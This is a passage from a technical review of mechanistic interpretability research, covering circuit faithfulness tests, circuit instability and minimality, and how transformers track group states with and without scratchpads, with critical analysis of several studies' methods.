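Most losses under resampling are small. With 100 held-out prompts, each prompt counts for one percentage point, so some of these pairs could easily swap order on a new sample. But among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling lost at least five points.

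A more basic problem is that the held-out measure also uses resampling. Running a circuit requires replacing the activations in the rest of the model, and Geng and colleagues used activations from other prompts. The mean and zero columns therefore partly measure how far those ablations disagree with resampling, and the held-out ranking may suffer from context distortion too. In the resampling column, the two measures use the same ablation but different prompts. KL divergence also compares whole distributions, while agreement compares only the top answers, which a tiny change can flip if two answers are nearly tied.

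To test whether distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals from outside each circuit to their values in the intact model. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair on the first set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the held-out set. This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals, typically the input to one component, was enough.

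This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to misranking in the selected pairs. It is weaker evidence about how often distortion is the main cause, because two circuits can be ranked in only two orders and the search had up to 50 chances to reverse the ranking. Restoration also can't be used as a new faithfulness test, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit would never have computed on its own. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

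### More than one explanation can fit

More than one circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score. In the max(h1, h2) model, h1 alone, h2 alone and the pair are all perfectly faithful. Completeness rules out the first two, but it is much harder to test in a real model.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations in networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR, or parity, of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, and each could have several interpretations in terms of logic gates.

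Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two versions have different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR by copying the activations of candidate neurons from one input to another, as in the test for the carry in addition. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several sets of neurons.

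Several explanations can fit these networks unusually easily because XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different variables can match the same activations by coincidence. An explanation of how a model updates a state in A5 has to fit 3,600 combinations of state and element, so a coincidental match is less likely. But nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large model, so the number of alternatives is unknown.

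### The circuit changes with the prompts

A second problem is that discovery methods may return a different circuit each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge has a separate effect on each pair of inputs, and discovery estimates the average effect from a limited sample of pairs, then applies a cut-off. A small change in the estimated average can therefore add or remove an edge.

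They measured the overlap between two sets of edges, E₁ and E₂, with the *Jaccard index*:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If two circuits have 500 edges each and share 400, their Jaccard index is 400/600, or 0.67. Two random selections of 1% of GPT-2 small's edges would have an index of about 0.005, so even a modest overlap can be far above chance.

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model). They repeated discovery on 100 resampled sets of prompts, and varied the wording, the counterfactuals and the settings of the method. Almost all of these variations changed the circuits considerably. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they also calculated the effect of every edge exactly and found that it varied widely from one input to another. Approximating these effects with gradients added more noise.

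Averaging over more prompts reduces the error caused by variation between inputs, but that variation is a serious problem for edges whose average effect is close to the cut-off. The parity head's effects of +0.33 and −0.33 cancel out, so its true average is zero, but the average measured over 100 random prompts has a standard error of 0.033. Whether such a head is included in the circuit could depend on which prompts the researcher drew.

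Seth and colleagues, by contrast, report that EAP and two of its variants produce highly stable circuits across resampled data. The results may differ partly because the two groups use different units. Seth and colleagues' toolkit stores scores for components or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare edges. Two circuits can contain the same components but share few edges.

### Different edges, same algorithm

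Two circuits with different edges may still update the state in the same way. For example, if two heads each carry the last written state to the final position, one search might keep the first head and another might keep the second.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this possibility on a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They divided tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times on each band and three times on a mixed control set, which produced 75 circuits.

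Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those from rare tokens were larger, but this doesn't show that the models handle rare and common tokens in different ways. Edges found only in one band also helped on the others, and swapping activations between bands showed that the internal representations were interchangeable. In all the models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band found different edges. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had similar results.

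A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the test detected this difference in both the circuits' edges and their behaviour.

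The main test could still have missed small differences. It had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It also ignored token positions and individual features. Positions matter more in state tracking than in many other tasks, because two circuits with the same components could update the state at different tokens.

So a different set of edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism. A more informative test for state tracking is to run the circuits on inputs where the candidate algorithms disagree, such as the parity prompts that change only the last written state or only an earlier input. If two circuits respond the same way to both changes, the difference in their edges probably doesn't matter for explaining how the model tracks the state.

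This reply only partly answers the objection. It explains how different edges can carry out one algorithm, but the XOR networks also fitted two different algorithms. To choose between them, a researcher needs an input or intervention for which they predict different results. Such a test may not exist if the algorithms differ only in how a researcher labels the same activations.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

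Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Testing every subset to find the smallest is impossible in practice, as Méloux and colleagues note, citing the complexity analysis by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024). One alternative is to look for a circuit that meets a weaker condition than being the smallest.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Their example is a model that takes the XOR (⊕) of six components, v₁ to v₆, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0 respectively. Equal values cancel, so the whole model outputs x₂, as does every circuit in the table.

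| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Testing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the locally minimal circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is sufficient on its own.

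The weakest kind is easy to find. If we remove components one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full model is faithful and the empty circuit is not. Adolfi and colleagues showed that a binary search can find such a removal, which takes about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. We then know only that the resulting circuit contains at least one edge whose removal breaks it.

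ACDC goes through a circuit's edges once and removes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. A single pass like this, over edges or other components, can fail to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it does find one if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness tests often lack this property. In the XOR example, v₁ is faithful on its own, but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful because the two together output x₂ ⊕ x₁.

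If faithfulness is monotonic, blocking sets give a more direct way to find the smallest circuit. A *blocking set* is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest selection that includes at least one member of each blocking set. For max(h1, h2), the only minimal blocking set is the pair, so either head is enough. For min(h1, h2), each head is a blocking set on its own, so the circuit needs both. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. Some circuits from their simpler search reached that limit.

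These definitions conflict with completeness when a model has redundant parts. The pair h1 and h2 is complete and meets Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, but it is not even locally minimal, because the circuit still works with only one of the heads.

### Guarantees instead of samples

Faithfulness scores normally come from a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous region. For a given tolerance δ, they require

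‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input

A second guarantee covers the values that replace the activations of components outside the circuit. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the model's for every set of activations those components could have on inputs from a given region. Proving either guarantee involves joining a copy of the circuit to the full model and using software to bound how far their outputs can differ.

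Hadad and colleagues tested this on vision networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, circuits that passed an ordinary test on sampled inputs met the first guarantee only 19.2% of the time. Using the proof as the test during the search raised this to 100%, and the average circuit grew only from about 13 neurons to 16. The time per circuit rose from 0.3 seconds to about 10 minutes on MNIST, and from 0.2 seconds to about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The average circuit size in these experiments was at most about 66 neurons or image filters. They acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

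A continuous guarantee is also less useful for word problems than for images, because a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, while a vector near the embedding of a group element is usually not a valid input. But short word problems have few enough inputs to test them all. There are 1,024 parity sequences of length ten. If a model updates A5 states from a scratchpad and the earlier part of the prompt is fixed, there are 3,600 combinations of last state and new element. Pairing each with every possible source of replacement values gives about 13 million runs, which is manageable for a small model. Such a test would amount to a proof for those prompts, but longer prompts soon become too numerous to test. There are about 6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of ten A5 elements.

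### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also test discovery methods on models whose circuits they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits compiled from programs. On these models, ACDC was substantially better than learned masks at finding the correct circuits, but the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

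Geng and colleagues used ten of these models to check their findings on misranking. In one model, zero ablation gave an edited circuit a better score than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, but those edited circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on held-out prompts. With resampling, an edited circuit scored better in only 1.1% of comparisons. In another model, the known circuit matched the model's answers 97.8% of the time, while circuits from EAP-IG matched them 100% of the time. So even when the ablation works reasonably well, the circuit with the highest agreement isn't necessarily the one the developers built in.

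These models are much simpler than ordinary language models. Each implements a single algorithm, so a discovery method doesn't have to separate the task from everything else the model does. *InterpBench* describes them as a minimum test, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to give faithful results in a large language model. A method that passes could still fail on a model that has learned to update and recount at the same time.

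## The circuit of a model that writes down each state

Zhang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a transformer that had learned its task from examples, so they had no built-in circuit to compare their findings with. They used the word problems of Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, and trained models to write every state into a scratchpad. To predict the fifth state for ten inputs, for example, the model reads

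m₁ m₂ … m₁₀ : q₁ q₂ q₃ q₄

and should output q₅. An automaton needs only two of these tokens, the last written state q₄ and the new element m₅. The last written state is easy to find because it is always the final token. The new element is at a different position at every step, so the model has to locate it among the inputs.

### What the models learned

Before searching for a circuit, Zhang and colleagues compared several architectures, each with one layer and 512 dimensions. The transformer with a scratchpad learned all three groups at every length they tried, up to 100. So did an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored vector at each input. A transformer that received meaningless "pause" tokens instead of written states failed on longer sequences, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

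In a harder test, each training sequence drew its elements from a single class, while the test sequences drew on the whole group. For A5, the classes were the 20 permutations that rotate three objects, the 24 that rotate all five, and the remaining 16. The transformer with a scratchpad still made no errors. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it uses the written states as well as the inputs, because a method based only on patterns in the inputs would have faced unfamiliar mixtures. They accept that this doesn't rule out every shortcut. The LSTM failed this test even though its design is suited to updating a state, so a failure by the transformer would have been harder to interpret.

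### Where patching had an effect

To find the circuit, they trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture on sequences of 2 to 20 elements until its test accuracy reached 99%. They then patched each MLP layer and each attention head on A5 prompts, using random counterfactuals with a different next state.

Patching had large effects in two places, the first MLP layer at the position of the new element and the late MLP layers at the last position. Patching single attention heads had little effect. The pattern was much the same at every step of the scratchpad, except that the early location moved along the inputs as the new element changed.

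In the logit lens, the first MLP layer's output raises the logit of the element's own token. This suggests that the layer prepares the element for later layers, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as part of the embedding. The patching result shows that the answer depends on this output.

We can infer less about the model's method from the late MLP layers, because with random pairs these layers could have a large effect both if the model updates the last state and if it recounts the inputs.

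### Assigning neurons to states

To see what the late layers compute, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each MLP layer raised the logit of the correct state. The last three layers produced most of the increase, and the final one accounted for 72% of it on average.

They then looked at individual neurons. The next state depends only on the new element and the previous state, which in A5 form 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs. Exactly 60 pairs lead to any given state, because for each element there is just one previous state that it turns into that state. Zhang and colleagues assigned neurons to states as follows:

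1. List the 60 pairs that lead to each state.
2. Record the neuron's activation on all 3,600 pairs.
3. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to get a logit for every state. Give each pair the logit of the state it leads to.
4. Multiply each pair's activation by its logit, which gives the neuron's contribution to the correct answer.
5. Select the 60 pairs with the highest products.
6. Compare this selection with each state's list, and assign the neuron to a state if the *F1 score* is at least 0.2.

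The F1 score combines precision P, the share of selected pairs that are on the list, with recall R, the share of the list that was selected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The selection and the list each contain 60 pairs, so P, R and F1 all equal the fraction of pairs that appear in both. A score of 0.2 means 12 shared pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a random selection would share one pair with the list on average, which gives a score of 0.017.

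The procedure assigned 90.0% of neurons in the last MLP layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it, and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of neurons in the last layer had a perfect score.

The comparison with 0.017 makes these percentages look more impressive than they are, partly because the procedure compares each selection with 60 lists and needs only one match. Even so, the best match for a random selection would share about four pairs, for a score of about 0.065, well below the threshold.

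Step 4 causes a more serious problem. Suppose a neuron raises one state's logit by 2 and every other state's by 0.5, and its activation varies randomly between 0 and 1 regardless of the pair. No product for the other states could exceed 0.5, but about 45 of the favoured state's 60 products would. The neuron would score about 0.75 even though its activation contains no information about the state. If its activation were a positive constant, it would get a perfect score. Shuffling the activations among the pairs before step 4 would give a fairer baseline.

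Another of their measurements avoids this problem. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues took the neurons with the highest activations, without multiplying by any logits, and checked what fraction belonged to the correct next state. In the last layer, this precision was 0.797, compared with about 1/60 if activations were unrelated to the state. Many of these neurons therefore respond to particular states, whatever the exact percentage is.

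The recall was only 0.253, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that different neurons represent the same state at different steps. Recall could also be low because they selected too few neurons, but they don't report how many they selected. For any one prompt, precision divided by recall equals the number of neurons assigned to the state divided by the number selected. Average precision divided by average recall is about 3, so they probably selected about a third as many neurons as belonged to the state. In that case, recall could not have been much higher than 0.32, even if every selected neuron had belonged to the state.

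State-specific neurons in the last layer also suggest that the update begins earlier. In parity, a neuron that responds only when the next state is 1 must be active when the last state and new input differ, and inactive when they are equal. A neuron applies its non-linear function to a single weighted sum. If the residual stream held only separate copies of the state and the input, the sums for the two unequal cases would add up to the same total as the sums for the two equal cases, so no threshold could have both unequal cases above it and both equal cases below it.

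The same argument applies to A5 if we ignore the effect of normalisation. If a neuron in the last layer responds only to the 60 pairs that lead to one state, earlier layers must already have combined the state and the element in some way. The 72% figure therefore shows where the answer becomes visible with the logit lens, and much of the update may happen before that.

### Compression and distinction

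An automaton's behavior from a given state doesn't depend on how it reached that state. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model shares this property by measuring the overlap between the sets of neurons that two prompts activate. If the prompts lead to the same state, their *compression* is the Jaccard index of the two sets. If they lead to different states, their *distinction* is 1 minus the Jaccard index.

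For example, suppose A activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, B activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, and C activates 4, 6, 7 and 8. A and B share three of the five neurons they activate between them, so their compression is 0.6. A and C share one of seven, so their distinction is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. In a model whose neurons depend only on the next state, with a separate set for each state, both measures would be 1.

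In the last MLP layer, the average of the two measures was 0.991 on A5, 0.992 on A4 × Z5 and 0.997 on Z60. A larger GPT-2 model gave similar results on A5.

A single average of compression and distinction is hard to interpret because only one pair of prompts in 60 leads to the same state. If every pair counts equally and distinction is perfect, a compression of only 0.46 gives an average of 0.991. If the two measures count equally, each must be at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues don't say which average they used. Their plots of the scores for all pairs look uniformly close to 1, but same-state pairs take up only a sixtieth of the area. Reporting compression separately would resolve the ambiguity.

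A model could get perfect scores without updating the last written state. If it recounted the inputs instead, it would still need to produce the same token whenever two prompts led to the same state, and its last layer could have the same state-specific neurons. Distinguishing the two methods requires changing the scratchpad.

### False and missing states

Zhang and colleagues did this by inserting false states. The model still predicted the next state almost perfectly when they changed earlier written states, but its accuracy fell to 0.017 when they changed the last one. As with the altered parity prompts, these results are evidence against the model recounting the inputs or starting from an earlier state, and good evidence that it depends on the last written state.

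They are weaker evidence that it updates a false state correctly. Accuracy here means giving the true next state. In a group, an element never takes two different states to the same next state, so a model that correctly updated a false state would never give the true next state, and its accuracy would be 0 rather than 0.017.

The reported figure is 1/60, which is what random guessing would give. A model that correctly updated from the replacement state would give the same figure if the researchers drew replacements from all 60 states, because one in 60 would happen to be the true state. Counting how often the model's answer was the false state combined with the new element would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report this.

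Training on prompts with a false last state raised accuracy on such prompts from 0.017 to 0.896. To answer these prompts correctly, the model needs a source for the true previous state other than the last token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it uses the preceding position. If the last token should be q₄, the model has to predict q₄ at the position of q₃, so the residual stream there can contain the true q₄ even if the next token is false.

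Probes at the last position could read the false state in every layer up to the final one. In the final layer, they identified the correct next state with an average accuracy of 0.943 and the true previous state with 0.379. Blocking attention to the preceding position in the final layer reduced accuracy for the next state from above 0.9 to almost zero. The same block had little effect on a model trained without false states, so training with false states probably created a route that the original model doesn't need.

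The explanation requires the true q₄ to be available at the preceding position before the final layer, because attention in that layer can only read what earlier layers have written. In the model trained on correct scratchpads, however, the final MLP layer provided most of the logit increase. Training on false states may have shifted some of this computation to earlier layers, or the weaker signal from those layers may be enough.

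The repaired model is more accurate, but its scratchpad is a less reliable record of its computation. If the model ignores a false q₄ and uses a hidden copy of the true q₄, someone reading the scratchpad will be wrong about which state the model started from.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on scratchpads with some intermediate states missing. At the last position, probes could identify the next state and the two after it. Suppressing the next state reduced the probe's accuracy on the state after it almost to zero. They conclude that the model computes skipped states one after another in successive layers. This is plausible, but they measured the effect on a probe and not on the model's answer, and they don't report suppressing an unrelated state as a control.

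### How the new element reaches the last position

The new element and the last written state are at different positions, so some attention heads must bring information about both to the same position, even though patching single heads had little effect.

The large effect of the first MLP layer already implies this, because that layer's output at the new element's position can influence the answer only through heads that read from there. Zhang and colleagues examined the heads with the largest effects and found that some heads at the last position attended directly to the new element. Others collected information from all the inputs and stored it at the colon's position, where heads at later positions could read it.

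In an experiment left out of the published paper, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the new element. A probe at that position could normally identify the element with more than 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers, except the final layer, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when this attention was blocked. The information at the colon was still available, but the model apparently could not use it to recover the element. The researchers suggested that the model needs the direct copy to pick the matching element out of the mixture at the colon.

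This result is compatible with the low scores for single heads if several heads carry the same element. Replacing one head's output leaves the other copies intact, but blocking attention to the element removes every copy, and patching the first MLP layer changes what all of these heads carry.

The relative-probability score can also make the heads look less important than they are. If patching a head halves the correct answer's probability but leaves the counterfactual answer's unchanged, the score is 0.5. Patching a late MLP layer can give a score in the thousands by raising the probability of a counterfactual answer that was very unlikely. On a colour scale that covers both scores, the head would seem to have no effect.

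Patching groups of heads would help distinguish redundancy from an effect of the score. Path patching from the first MLP layer to the late MLP layers would show which heads carry the element.

The circuit is incomplete until someone identifies those heads. Zhang and colleagues don't report running it with everything else ablated, so its faithfulness is unknown. A circuit made only of the first and late MLP layers could not work on varied prompts, because the late layers could not receive the current element if every head's output came from another prompt. A faithful circuit would have to include some heads, and Zhang and colleagues don't establish which ones are sufficient. They also don't compare the circuit with others of the same size or test its completeness.

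### Sequences longer than those in training

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on sequences of up to 20 elements and tested them on longer ones. They removed GPT-2's position embeddings for this experiment because models with absolute or relative embeddings barely generalised. The table shows the results.

| Sequence length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
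| Transformer with scratchpad | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule for combining a state with an element is the same at step 25 as at step 5, so a model that had learned it could still fail at step 25 if it could not find the 25th input. The collapse therefore suggests that the problem lies in the attention heads that locate the new element, which are the part of the circuit the study covers least.

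The neuron measurements don't settle this. Precision and recall in the last MLP layer both fell once the scratchpad was longer than any in training, but the same drop would also occur if the heads fetched the wrong element and the MLP layers then updated the state correctly. A more direct test would be to check whether the wrong answers are the states that a neighbouring input would have produced.

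On sequences longer than those in training, up to about 150% of the training length, precision rose again during the last few steps. Zhang and colleagues call this a "U-turn" and take it as a sign that activating the correct neurons may not be the main obstacle.

### Editing written states in two smaller groups

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked more closely at how attention reads a written state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on word problems with up to six moves, using two groups in which the order of moves matters. D8 consists of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and Q8 consists of the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k.

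They describe each state with two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits v depend only on which moves occurred and how often, while the hidden bit h also depends on their order. The model writes one token for the visible bits and another for the hidden bit after each move. In both groups, the hidden bit follows the rule

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ⊕ c(mₜ, vₜ₋₁)

where c is a fixed table of zeros and ones. Flipping the previous hidden bit therefore always flips the next one, but whether the next one should be 0 or 1 depends on the move.

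Shih and colleagues changed this bit inside the model by shifting the layer-12 activation at the hidden-bit token towards its average for the opposite bit. They edited only 16 directions and left the token itself unchanged. The model's next hidden bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. One direction was enough in Q8 and two in D8. When they kept the edited state and changed the upcoming move, the prediction usually changed as the rule requires, so the edit was not simply pushing the model towards a fixed answer.

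They compared this model with the original Qwen model and with one trained on the same problems without intermediate states. A probe could read the hidden bit at the edited token perfectly in all three, since the token itself gives the bit. Only the model trained to write every state followed the edit, while the others stayed at chance. In those two models, the probe found information that the model doesn't use in the way the task requires.

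Shih and colleagues tested 38 candidates in layers 12 to 27 to find the route from the edited token to the next prediction. Most were *attention edges*, each being the attention from one token to another in one layer. The others were groups of weights that fine-tuning had added. The team blocked each candidate in turn and measured *selectivity*, the share of predictions that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original one.

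In Q8, blocking a single edge in layer 22, the attention from the predicting position to the hidden-bit token, reduced selectivity by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking the next-best candidate reduced it by only 15%, and blocking attention to the visible token had almost no effect. The result held on a second set of prompts.

In D8, no candidate removed more than 24%. Shih and colleagues therefore used two sets of prompts to choose four edges, then tested those edges on eight new sets. For each edge, the table shows how much selectivity the model lost when they blocked that edge alone, and how much less it lost when they blocked the other three instead of all four.

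| Edge | Loss when blocked alone | Reduction in the combined loss if left unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four | 0.532 | – |

The layer-23 edge seems to matter least when blocked alone, so a ranking based on single effects would have put it last. But leaving it open would prevent nearly half of the combined loss. The redundancy problem therefore also occurs in the route that carries a state.

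Across all ten sets, blocking the four edges removed 68.7% of the selectivity on average, just under the 70% that Shih and colleagues had set in advance as their threshold for strong evidence. Blocking these edges caused a larger loss than blocking 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four attention edges, whose median loss was 0.055. At least one random set caused a larger loss, 1.022, so these are not necessarily the four most important edges.

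These tests explain the effect of the edit better than they explain ordinary predictions. In Q8, with the layer-22 edge blocked and no edit, the model still predicted the correct hidden bit 82% of the time on one set of prompts and 79% on the other, so it must have another way to compute the bit.

When the edge was blocked after an edit, selectivity was 0.035, meaning that the model gave the edited and original answers about equally often. That other route therefore doesn't simply carry the original bit, since that should usually have brought back the original answer. Shih and colleagues also restored the blocked edge's output from the edited run, and selectivity returned to its earlier value. This doesn't show that the edge is sufficient, because restoring the output undid the only change.

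The search also didn't test individual heads, MLP layers or neurons. It shows where the model reads the written bit to make its prediction, but not which component combines that bit with the move. Zhang and colleagues describe MLP neurons in detail but don't identify a sufficient set of heads, so neither study tests a complete circuit on its own.

Shih and colleagues repeated the edit in Mistral-7B, where predictions followed the edited state 93% of the time in Q8 and 94% in D8. They searched for a circuit only in Qwen. Most of their tests supplied a correct scratchpad up to the edit. When Qwen wrote its own, only 46% of scratchpads in Q8 and 77% in D8 were correct up to that point. In the correct ones, the next bit followed the edit 66% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8.

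Another limitation is that the inputs were only two moves and their inverses, not all eight elements of each group. Zhang and Li show that when the only inputs in D8 are a quarter-turn and a reflection, the state depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the quarter-turns, the quarter-turns at even positions, and the reflections. Allowing the inverse quarter-turn adds only one more parity to track. A model could therefore compute every state from these parities without reading its scratchpad.

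The edits show that Qwen uses the written bit, but the route that remains after blocking could involve counting. In Zhang and Li's experiments, models trained on just these two moves also did poorly when the inputs could be any element of the group. A model that handles all eight elements may therefore use different attention edges from the ones Shih and colleagues found.

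## Circuits that compute the state in one forward pass

A model without a scratchpad has no written state to start from, so it has to combine all the updates inside its layers. If it predicts a state after every update, each position needs its own result. Li and colleagues studied how trained models do this on the word problems of S3 and S5. For each group, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained language models to output the running product at every position. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 12 layers. They first listed algorithms a transformer might use, then worked out what patching and probing should show for each.

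### Candidate algorithms

The *sequential algorithm* extends the product by one permutation per layer. For eight permutations, a₁ to a₈, applied from left to right, position 2 computes a₁a₂ in the first layer, position 3 uses that result to compute a₁a₂a₃ in the second, and position 8 reaches its state in layer 7. A 12-layer model could compose at most 13 permutations this way, so this algorithm could not explain success on sequences of 100.

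The *parallel algorithm* finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. S3 has such an algorithm, but S5 probably doesn't. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, either alone or followed by one fixed swap, and each swap reverses the direction of later rotations. A model can first count the swaps before each position, then add up the rotations modulo 3, with a minus sign wherever that count is odd.

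The *associative algorithm* is the pairwise multiplication described earlier, in which each layer can double the number of permutations that a position covers. The table shows what the even positions hold.

| After | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | a₂ | a₄ | a₆ | a₈ |
| Layer 1 | a₁a₂ | a₃a₄ | a₅a₆ | a₇a₈ |
| Layer 2 | a₁a₂ | a₁a₂a₃a₄ | a₃a₄a₅a₆ | a₅a₆a₇a₈ |
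| Layer 3 | a₁a₂ | a₁a₂a₃a₄ | a₁ to a₆ | a₁ to a₈ |

Position 8 uses the product at position 7 in layer 1, at position 6 in layer 2 and at position 4 in layer 3. Seven layers are enough for 128 permutations. Many of the intermediate products are not world states. For example, a₅a₆a₇a₈ gives the combined effect of the second half of the sequence, but not where the objects are.

Li and colleagues call their fourth candidate the *parity-associative algorithm*, and they knew of no earlier proposal for it. The model first computes the parity of the state in a fixed number of layers by counting the odd permutations. Parity alone leaves three possible states in S3 and 60 in S5, so the model computes the rest of the state, the *parity complement*, by associative steps.

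Li and colleagues mention that a model might instead approximate states with a complex collection of heuristics. In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues concluded that a model of the board game Othello does this.

### Prefix patching

To distinguish the candidates, Li and colleagues changed only the first permutation, a₁. In a group, this always changes the final product. They ran the model on the changed sequence and, at one layer, restored the clean residual stream at every position up to position t. They call this *prefix patching*. If the clean answer returns, the restored positions still held all the information about the original a₁ that the model needed. If it doesn't, some of that information had already moved past position t.

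In the associative algorithm, the effect of a₁ on the final answer passes from position 1 to position 2, then 4, then 8. Position 1 still holds a₁ after the first layer, but the answer at position 8 no longer depends on that copy, so restoring position 1 alone at that point has no effect. The next table gives the shortest prefix that restores the full answer at position 8, assuming that the parallel algorithm gathers the inputs in layer 2 and the parity-associative algorithm computes parity in layer 1.

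| Restored after | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative, same parity | Parity-associative, different parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns depend on whether the clean and changed sequences end in states of the same parity. When the parities differ, position 8 already holds the wrong parity after layer 2 but has not yet received the first half's contribution to the complement. Restoring the first four positions at that point therefore gives position 8 the right complement but the wrong parity, a combination that may match neither sequence's answer.

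### What the trained models did

Some trained models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Both kinds appeared in S3 and in S5, even among models that differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The parallel algorithm's absence in S3 is informative because a fixed-depth solution exists there. The parity-associative models take the parallel algorithm's first step, counting the odd permutations, but then use associative steps for the rest of the computation.

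Separating the pairs by parity supported this interpretation. In the associative models, the required prefix grew exponentially with depth for both same-parity and different-parity pairs. In the parity-associative models, it also grew exponentially for same-parity pairs, while the results for different-parity pairs showed that the models compute parity at roughly layers 3 to 5.

Probes agreed with the patching results. In both types of model, linear probes recovered the states of progressively longer sequences in deeper layers. In parity-associative models trained on S3, the probe gave the correct state a probability of about one third at around layer 2, as expected if only parity were available. In associative models, a linear probe could read parity only from the final layer, or not at all.

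Li and colleagues also set the residual stream to zero at one position at a time. If position 8 uses the associative algorithm, every position matters at the embedding, only the even positions matter after layer 1, and only positions 4 and 8 matter after layer 2. The trained models followed this pattern. Prefix patching shows which positions are enough to restore the answer, and zeroing adds evidence about which ones the model needs. But zeros can also insert false information, so some of the damage may not come from the missing products.

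The attention patterns also differed. Early layers of the parity-associative models contained *parity heads*, which attend mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest scores were 90% and 86% in a parity-associative model for S3, and 84% and 81% in one for S5. No head exceeded 6% in the associative models they scored.

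These heads are plausible parts of a circuit for parity, but the attention pattern doesn't explain how they work. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that splits them equally among the odd permutations could produce much the same output for three as for thirty. To encode the count, it would also need to attend to something else as a reference, or work with other heads. Li and colleagues don't report ablating the heads, so we don't know whether the model needs them to compute parity.

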